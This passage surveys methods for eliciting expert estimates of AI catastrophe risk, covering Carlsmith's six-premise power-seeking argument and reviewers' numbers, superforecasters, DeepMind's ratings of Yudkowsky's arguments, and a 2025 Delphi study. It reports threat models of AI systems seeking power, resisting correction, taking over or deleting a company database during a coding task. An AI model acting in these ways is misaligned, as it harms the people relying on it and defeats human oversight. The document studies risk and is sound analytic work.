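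Some critics also distrusted the funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available and sees AI as a serious threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that people in the AI field were becoming less willing to let the movement set their agenda. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that beliefs within AI Impacts varied more than outsiders assumed. In the FAQ she adds that money for this work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please funders. Her replies don't show that the questions are neutral, but the full questionnaire is public, so critics can check it for slanted wording.

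The most basic objection is that respondents have not analysed the risks, so their answers are not worth much. Dietterich doubted that most of them were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the survey doesn't ask them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this, and in her FAQ she describes the forecasts as rough estimates that are probably unreliable. She defends collecting them because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that some do. She also argues that governments act on guesses about AI whether or not they say so, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

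Her first argument, that worry is widespread, works even if the numbers are poor. It requires only that a large share of researchers give extinction a probability they wouldn't ignore in everyday life, as they have under every wording. The second argument depends on the numbers being accurate, because a policymaker weighing extinction against the benefits of AI has to know whether to take a 5% estimate literally, and the survey can't establish that. Dietterich wanted funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Grace similarly writes in her FAQ that more dedicated analysis is often a better response to the survey than acting on its exact numbers.

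## Asking about the steps of an argument instead of whole scenarios

Van Erven complained that the AI Impacts survey asked about extinction without giving a mechanism. Another kind of questionnaire takes a single mechanism, splits it into steps and asks how likely each step is. Respondents answer each question on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the answers gives the probability of the whole chain:

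P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B).

If two people arrive at different totals, their answers to the separate steps show where they disagree.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, applies this method to catastrophe through misaligned AI. Carlsmith's worry resembles Christiano's about influence-seeking systems, since power is useful for almost any goal. The report concerns what he calls "APS systems", which beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over humans. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each of his estimates assumes that the earlier premises are true.

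| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
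| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Stopping the multiplication earlier gives the probability of less complete disasters. For example, the first four premises imply a 13.5% chance of at least $1 trillion of damage.

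Carlsmith called his numbers "highly-unstable". When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising the first five estimates modestly, to 75%, 85%, 50%, 72% and 48%, would be enough to double the total.

The 5% estimate covers only misaligned systems that seek power, so it leaves out misuse and war. It includes both takeover by one system and loss of influence to many systems, which were separate options in the 2021 survey. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that defining a risk narrowly makes the estimate smaller and could give readers a false sense of security. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, estimated 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and roughly 35–40% for any existential catastrophe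 involving AI.

### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and published twelve of the reviews. The instructions, reproduced in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), were to read the report and then answer written questions. Unlike most survey respondents, the reviewers had therefore studied a detailed argument before giving any numbers. The table lists their estimates from the highest total to the lowest, with Carlsmith's own for comparison.

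| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% (4–6 together) | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
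| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
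| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares, who has the highest total, skipped the premise about incentives and merged the last three. The highest reviewer who answered all six is Daniel Kokotajlo, and the lowest is the philosopher David Thorstad. Dividing Kokotajlo's answers by Thorstad's shows how much each premise contributes to the gap:

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Ratio |
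|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 77% | 75% | 1.03 |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 3. Alignment hard | 75% | 0.1% | 750 |
| 4. Major damage | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| 5. Loss of power | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| Product | 44% | 0.00002% | about 2 million |

Premises 3 and 5 account for nearly all of the difference between Thorstad's total and Kokotajlo's. If Thorstad used Kokotajlo's answers to these two premises and kept his own answers to the other four, his total would rise from 0.00002% to about 3%. They agree almost exactly on whether the systems will be possible by 2070 and on whether permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humans would lose power permanently. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and thought there were many ways the world could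 miss useful warnings, such as smaller failures that alert people in time.

Thorstad's answers are extreme, but premises 3 and 5 also show the largest gaps between Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel, who has the next-lowest product among those who answered all six. Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's. His answer is 5 times Garfinkel's on premise 3 and 3.2 times on premise 5. The next-largest gap is 2.6 times on premise 1, because Garfinkel expected the technology to take longer.

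People who give the same overall probability can also disagree about the steps, and a survey of overall probabilities alone would miss this. David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems will be possible by 2070, but a 95% chance of major damage if misaligned ones were tempting to deploy. The engineer put the first probability at 90% and the second at 10%, expecting early warnings to prevent the worst failures.

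A funder chose the twelve people it consulted, so they can't represent the field, and Carlsmith's own numbers may have influenced them. Four of the twelve gave exactly his 80% for incentives, and Aschenbrenner repeated three of his six figures. People who are unsure often stay close to a number they have just read, though these respondents may have agreed with him.

### Superforecasters and the later premises

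Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record at predicting events. Good Judgment, a company that organises them, had 21 of them review the report. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares their medians with his original estimates:

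| Premise | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 58% | 40% |
| 4. Major damage | 25% | 65% |
| 5. Loss of power | 5% | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Total, asked directly or multiplied | 1% (direct) | 5% (multiplied) |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42% and his to 21%, so they thought it about twice as likely that the world would have strong reasons to build such systems and great difficulty making them safe. But they expected people to contain the problem, so their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his.

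Part of the gap concerns values. Premise 6 is about how bad it would be if AI systems permanently took power from humans, which Carlsmith saw as largely an ethical question on which he had less reason to defer to forecasters. But replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The gap on premise 5, where they gave 5% and he gave 40%, makes much more difference. He said that the results had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but that the written arguments had not moved him much.

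### Whether multiplying makes the total too low

Several reviewers thought the six-step format lowered the overall estimate, a problem that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith accepts that the format can bias an estimate in three ways.

A catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one that doesn't look attractive. A system that falls short of the definition might also seek power. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two to cover these cases.

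People may also avoid giving high probabilities. If the right probability for each of the six premises is 95%, their combined probability is about 74%. Someone who cautiously answers 85% for each premise gets 38%, about half as much, even though each answer looks reasonable.

The remaining problem is that respondents may estimate the chance of a step without fully accounting for the earlier ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Before anything has happened, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying the three estimates gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has a 68% chance. If that happens too, the third has about a 76% chance. The correct total is 0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76, or 26%, about twice as high.

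Some reviewers' comments suggest that this happened. In the discussion below *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Garfinkel wrote that he was a little surprised that his answers multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have created some downward bias, and Carlsmith agreed this was possible. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because of this problem.

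The superforecasters also gave a higher answer when asked directly, 1% compared with about 0.2% from multiplying their medians. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a product of medians need not match the median of the products. Good Judgment also asked each forecaster whether multiplying gave a higher or lower result than a direct estimate, and those answers are a better test than the two group figures.

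Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He argues, among other things, that survival should be treated as the outcome that requires many things to go right. If survival needs five successes, each with a 90% chance, its probability is 59%. Someone who cautiously writes 80% for each gets 33%, so with this framing, reluctance to give high numbers makes catastrophe look more likely. The direction of the bias depends on which outcome the questionnaire splits into steps. Splitting an outcome into alternative causes rather than steps tends to raise its total, as in the experiments with cars and patients.

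Carlsmith replies that a short argument can also be biased, because it may hide how many things have to happen. The flaws in multiplying probabilities don't show that a direct guess is better. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rephrased the premises in terms of things going well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He admits that neither version is much of a test, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The rephrased version also keeps the same steps, so it doesn't answer Soares's objection.

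Carlsmith's main aim was to help people argue productively, and the bias matters less for that aim than for the total probability. If Kokotajlo and Garfinkel both give answers that are too low, their totals will be too low, but comparing their answers can still show that they disagree most about premise 3. Vague wording is a bigger problem for productive argument. One superforecaster gave two different forecasts for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and one anonymous reviewer may have misread the last premise. Carlsmith thought that the overall probability of humans permanently losing power was less ambiguous than the separate premises. Some of the apparent disagreement about a step may therefore come from people reading it differently.

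Splitting an argument into steps also makes it easier to see what evidence supports it. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) matched Carlsmith's premises with the research then available. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in the goals they are given. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. She found little evidence that systems learn goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge from them later. Both findings are relevant to premise 3, but neither helps much with premise 5, which depends on how well people respond after things start going wrong.

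Multiplying the steps' probabilities also spreads people's totals far apart. The median of the twelve reviewers' totals is about 3%, while the mean is about 17%, mostly because Soares and Kokotajlo had much higher totals. Bates raised a similar issue with uncertainty about the steps themselves in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but he warned that means are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He preferred to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

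### Rating arguments at DeepMind

Surveys can also ask people whether they accept the arguments, instead of asking for probabilities. In 2022 eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, responded to a list of 43 arguments by Yudkowsky for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can) to end in catastrophe. They rated each argument on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and added comments, which the team published without names in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

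The eight respondents largely agreed that AI would not stop at human ability and that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system could easily take over. Most also accepted that a system that plans towards a goal tends to resist correction. They largely rejected the claim that safety requires a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by a small group that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. They thought the world needed to get out of the dangerous period, but that regulation and cooperation could achieve this.

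The team lists 16 of the 43 arguments as the most controversial among its members. They split on these claims, among others:

- The world can't cooperate to avoid building AGI.
- Weaker or narrower systems can't do enough to end the danger.
- Many alignment problems appear only above some level of intelligence.
- Rapid gains in ability will break many safety measures at once.
- Developers have no way to give a system particular inner goals or check that it has them.
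- Once a system's abilities start to extend to new situations, they extend further than its alignment.
- Several highly intelligent AIs would act as one, even if people tried to set them against each other.

In comments on the first claim, one person expected worldwide cooperation to be very difficult but thought an agreement between Western laboratories might be enough to buy time. On inner goals, two people mostly disagreed with the claim because they thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, might solve the problem. Others thought it was not yet good enough. These disputes resemble the ones between Carlsmith's reviewers. Nearly everyone surveyed at DeepMind accepted that a powerful misaligned system could take over, but they disagreed about how hard such systems would be to avoid and how well people would respond.

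People can agree with a step in an argument without thinking that it makes catastrophe likely. Members of DeepMind's alignment team often accepted a statement but rejected the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it. For example, one person mostly agreed that some problems would appear first in dangerous situations, but called this "misleadingly true" because researchers could create similar examples earlier. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* acknowledges that it would have been better to collect two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications for risk. Similarly, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he finds the arguments for catastrophic misalignment suggestive enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it, but sees no particularly compelling argument that it would happen by default.

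The published ratings also don't show whether the same people were consistently pessimistic or optimistic, because each row is sorted from most to least agreement and a column doesn't correspond to one person. The eight were only part of the team, and some rated Yudkowsky's original text while others rated short summaries of it. The post's author later commented that they expected the overall pattern still to hold but had not repeated the survey. They had hoped other groups would try it, but apparently none had.

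### Building scenarios from separate components

For *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) asked experts from the public and private sectors to rate the likelihood and impact of scenario components, such as takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI advances once it reaches a high level. They then combined the ratings into a picture of possible futures. The experts were more confident in a future with many interacting systems than in one with a single powerful AI agent. This fits the 2021 survey, in which most respondents had become less inclined to expect takeover by one system. The experts were also more concerned about alignment failures and influence-seeking.

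Asking about each component separately can cover many more scenarios than a fixed list. Four components with three possible values each make 81 combinations, but respondents need to rate only 12 values. However, separate ratings don't show which values are likely to occur together. Suppose experts give a fast takeoff a 30% chance and a serious alignment failure a 40% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. But a fast takeoff would leave less time to find and correct mistakes. If it raised the chance of failure to 70%, the chance of both would be 0.30 × 0.70 = 21%. The chance of failure after a slow takeoff would then have to be about 27% to keep the overall chance of failure at 40%.

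Both versions fit the experts' separate answers equally well, so a researcher who combines those answers has to assume the components are independent or decide how they are linked. Carlsmith's format avoids this by asking people to assume the earlier steps have happened when they judge each one. However, it covers only one route to catastrophe and relies on people making that assumption properly. A questionnaire about components could ask similar questions about the most important pairs, such as how likely an alignment failure would be after a fast takeoff and after a slow one.

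## Comparing many risks over several rounds: the 2025 Delphi study

Most surveys of AI risk ask each person once and don't show them anyone else's answer. In a Delphi study, the same experts answer over several rounds. Between rounds, they read the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Dalkey and Helmer published an early experiment with the method in 1963. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study comparing 24 AI risks, conducted with 272 experts in late 2025.

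### How the rounds work

In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could add their reasons. In October they saw histograms of the ratings, the comments with names removed, and summaries of them. The form already contained their earlier answers, which they could change or keep. In November the team repeated this with the October results.

The rounds are meant to remove disagreement caused by misread definitions or hasty reasoning, and anonymity is meant to keep experts from deferring to a famous colleague. Suppose one expert gives AI-driven concentration of power a 5% chance of catastrophe, thinking only of companies with large market shares, while another gives it 40%, thinking of a dictator who no longer needs human soldiers. After they read each other's reasons, the first may realise that the definition covers both cases and move to 30%. If the first expert instead stays at 5% because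 she thinks such a dictator would fail, the remaining gap is a real disagreement, which the method is supposed to preserve.

In comments that Saeri and colleagues excerpt in a supplement, one expert asked the others to read "vulnerability" as harm suffered, not harm caused. Another changed their scores for competition between AI developers after other comments persuaded them that quite severe scenarios can start with companies cutting corners on safety. A third kept their October answer on environmental harm.

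But anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to agree with the majority, because everyone can see how most of the others answered. The experts also had limited material to persuade each other with. The supplement reproduces part of the third-round feedback on misalignment, which lists 12 comments under "reasoning", although 125 experts had chosen to rate that risk.

The paper and supplement don't report how the spread of answers changed between September and November, so readers can't tell from them how much the rounds moved the experts toward agreement. The team has published its data, so others could calculate this. They would need to allow for dropouts, since only 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. Suppose eight experts answer 10% and two answer 60%. If those two leave, the mean falls from 20% to 10% and the disagreement disappears without anyone changing their mind.

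### Who took part

The team invited 826 people, whom it found through conference lists, publications, referrals and nominations by participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through a public self-nomination form or the team's professional networks, and the team could not track response rates for them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Nine worked at leading AI companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

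Experts only rated the severity of risks they said they knew about, so each risk had its own panel, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps out uninformed guesses, and the 2021 survey's rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios had a similar purpose. However, people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it.

### From 100 points to a severity score

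For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
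| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by the research group behind the study, explains how to turn the points into a score. If an expert gives the five levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, the mean severity is

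0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

This expert gives catastrophe, the top level, a 5% chance, and the chance of at least substantial harm is 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%.

A risk can have a higher mean severity than another and still be less likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose expert A assigns 0, 10, 40, 45 and 5 points to the five severity levels, from lowest to highest, and expert B assigns 20, 10, 15, 30 and 25. A's mean severity is 3.45 and B's is 3.30, although B thinks catastrophe is five times as likely. The mean treats the steps between levels as equal, but financial losses at the top level are at least ten times those at the level below. If every catastrophe cost exactly $100 billion, B's answers would imply an expected loss of at least $25 billion, and A's would imply at most about $9.5 billion.

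### The leading risks

Experts divided their points twice for each risk, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices without further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring people on particular figures, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

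The table shows the mean probability of catastrophe for seven risks, with 95% intervals where the paper's main text gives them. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, a trade news site. The one for misalignment is inferred from the paper, which reports that mitigations lowered the probability by 8 percentage points to 9%.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
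|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | below 3.44 | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | below 3.44 | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

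Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the four in the table plus inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The paper's "five most severe" risks are the five with the highest mean severity. They include false information but not misalignment, even though the experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe. The experts must therefore have placed more of their remaining points for misalignment on the lower levels. This may be because, as one expert's comment suggests, someone who imagines a single superintelligent system may expect it to be either aligned or disastrous, and so give little probability to the middle of the scale.

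Many of the intervals overlap, so the order of the leading risks could easily have been different with other experts. The intervals describe uncertainty about the mean, not the range of individual opinion, but they allow a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically lie from the mean. For dangerous capabilities it is about

(26.4 − 16.9) / (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points.

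The same calculation gives 20 to 29 points for the other four risks with intervals. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 points for the two groups compared earlier from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had no feedback rounds. The questions were different, but the Delphi experts evidently still disagreed a lot after three rounds. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation.

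Public descriptions can hide this disagreement. The experts divided points among all five levels, and the published figures are means. But MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, a page of charts from the project, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". A mean of 20% could come from 100 experts who each see a 20% chance of catastrophe, or from 20 who are certain of it and 80 who rule it out.

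All the experts were also asked which three of the 24 risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Overreliance on AI came eighth here but only twentieth by mean severity. This may be because people who did not specialise in the risk also answered this question, or because experts were worried about harms that the severity scale misses.

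### Misalignment and multi-agent risks

The study defines misalignment broadly, as AI systems acting in conflict with ethical standards or with human goals or values. In their comments in the later rounds, the experts still interpreted the term differently. Some argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values built into the model. Another replied that a system can do damage by pursuing a subtask nobody intended, as when a coding agent deletes a company's database during a larger job. This expert wrote that the same mistake with a national database of air passengers would cause chaos, and that an AI running laboratory experiments might create a deadly virus.

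The experts also disagreed about what form the danger would take. One extrapolated from current trends that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. A misaligned system with that ability could carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure, possibly before anyone noticed that it was misaligned. Another expert thought that many narrow systems, each pursuing its own target, were more likely within five years than a single superintelligence. That would mean many smaller failures, such as a system that harmfully maximises profit or manages a power grid.

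With mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by nearly half. Some experts hoped that monitoring AI systems for deception, or slowing AI progress, would help. Others expected only a small reduction and pointed out that nobody has a unified theory of how goals emerge in AI systems. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a large reduction might mean that a risk is easier to control, that work on it is already under way, or simply that the initial estimate was high and had further to fall. The starting level can't be the whole explanation, because the estimates for environmental harm and competitive dynamics both began at about 17% but fell to 12% and 7%, respectively.

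Multi-agent risks come from interactions between AI systems, such as collusion or one failure setting off others. They were not among the five most severe risks. The 109 experts who rated them gave catastrophe an average probability of between 5% and 10% with mitigations in place. One expert feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off when they behaved unexpectedly. This resembles Christiano's story of influence-seeking systems, although the agents need not be seeking influence. Another expert worried more about many systems coordinating faster than humans could intervene than about a sudden takeoff by the first highly capable system.

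A third expert described multi-agent systems as a catalyst for other risks rather than a separate risk, and thought that better transparency and controls could address the underlying problems. Experts who agreed might give multi-agent risks a low score and count the resulting disasters under other risks. One comment gave "ineffective alignment" the number of the multi-agent category, so some confusion about the definitions remained after the rounds.

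### What counts as a catastrophe

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the percentages together with the study's definition of catastrophe, which includes events far less severe than human extinction. A million deaths would be about one in 8,000 of the people alive today. A loss of $100 billion need not threaten humanity's long-term future, and it counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, because MIT FutureTech instructed experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached.

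One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who had each earned $100,000 a year were unemployed for a year, the harm would count as catastrophic because they would lose $100 billion in pay. Yet this could happen while society as a whole was flourishing. The question also doesn't specify whether losses accumulate. If they do, damage of $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe after five years.

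The expert who gave the software engineers example also asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, since the scale has no level for it. The gap arose after the team tested the scale with six experts, who thought the original $10 billion threshold was too low for a catastrophe because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left "severe" ending at $10 billion. It judged an extra level would make the scale harder to use without making the answers much more precise.

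Harms at the same level aren't necessarily equally severe, either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, although both count as "catastrophic". A forecasting tournament that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates for 2030 of only 0.01% to 0.35%. The tournament had different participants, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

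Dividing 100 points among five levels may also have pulled uncertain experts towards 20% for each, including the top one. That could help explain why the experts gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with mitigations in place.

### Why the 24 figures can't be added

A company racing its competitors might release a misaligned system that is skilled at hacking, and the system might then shut down power grids across several countries. This disaster would fit at least three categories: misalignment (the system's behaviour), dangerous capabilities (its hacking skills) and competitive dynamics (the rushed release). If experts gave this event a 10% chance and counted it in all three, adding the figures would give 30%.

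The dangerous capabilities category explicitly includes harm from misaligned systems, malicious people and system failures, so its 21.5% can't be added to the 17% for misalignment or the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues say in the supplement that they designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, but they acknowledge in a footnote to the paper that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in two of them.

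Experts also scored indirect causes in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its consequences fit better under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but using both makes the categories hard to compare.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the results don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 would only ever happen together, it is 10%. The real risks overlap and influence each other to an unknown degree, so we can't tell from the published figures where the chance lies between these extremes.

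Experts can avoid some of this ambiguity by estimating the parts of a precisely described event. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a modified Delphi procedure for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In their cyberattack models, experts estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. For example, 50 attackers making four attempts each per year, with a 5% chance of success and $20 million of damage per success, would cause an expected $200 million of damage a year. The method makes clear what each number refers to, but Murray and colleagues don't claim that it works for more diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market.

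### Comparison with the 2021 survey

According to Astral Codex Ten, the median respondent in the 2021 survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 50 years. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The Delphi study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become far more worried.

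The 2021 survey's main results can't be compared directly with the Delphi figures either, because they are conditional shares that had to total 100%. The Delphi experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe at all, and could give all of them high probabilities. Dividing the Delphi figures by their sum would not turn them into shares of existential risk, because the categories overlap and each risk may have a different chance of leading to an existential catastrophe.

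Even the ranking could change if, say, one in 1,000 catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks were existential, compared with one in 50 from misalignment. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks would then imply a 0.021% chance of an existential catastrophe, while the 17% for misalignment would imply 0.34%, about 16 times as much. The Delphi study therefore doesn't contradict the 2021 respondents, who attributed about half of existential risk to misaligned AI.

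The two studies can still be compared loosely. In both, several dangers received similar average ratings, while individual experts disagreed widely. The Delphi list also included power centralisation, which the 2021 list did not. Its high rating suggests that a future survey of existential scenarios should include it as a separate option, though the rating doesn't show how large its share would be.

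## Forecasting panels and debates between opposed camps

Some of the Delphi experts still interpreted the categories of harm differently after two rounds of comments. Forecasting panels try to prevent this by asking about events with exact definitions and dates. For example, they might ask whether an AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain year, rather than whether it will be "good at mathematics". Because anyone can check the answer, organisers can pay participants for being right. They can also recruit superforecasters, whose good records come mostly from political questions that had answers within two years.

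The Forecasting Research Institute has run several such projects on AI risk. Its research director argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, because they assume the risks are big enough to matter, but hardly ever give a number. He wants people to state these numbers openly, even though experts and accurate forecasters "might both be wrong".

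### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month contest in 2022 among 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

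The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they also asked participants to predict how others would answer the long-range questions. They could score these predictions at once. This method rewards people for knowing their colleagues' opinions, which may be wrong. The participants most worried about AI expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

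| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The AI experts rated an AI-caused catastrophe nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times as likely. Experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was widest for AI. The AI figures combine every way AI could kill people, so they don't separate misalignment from misuse or war.

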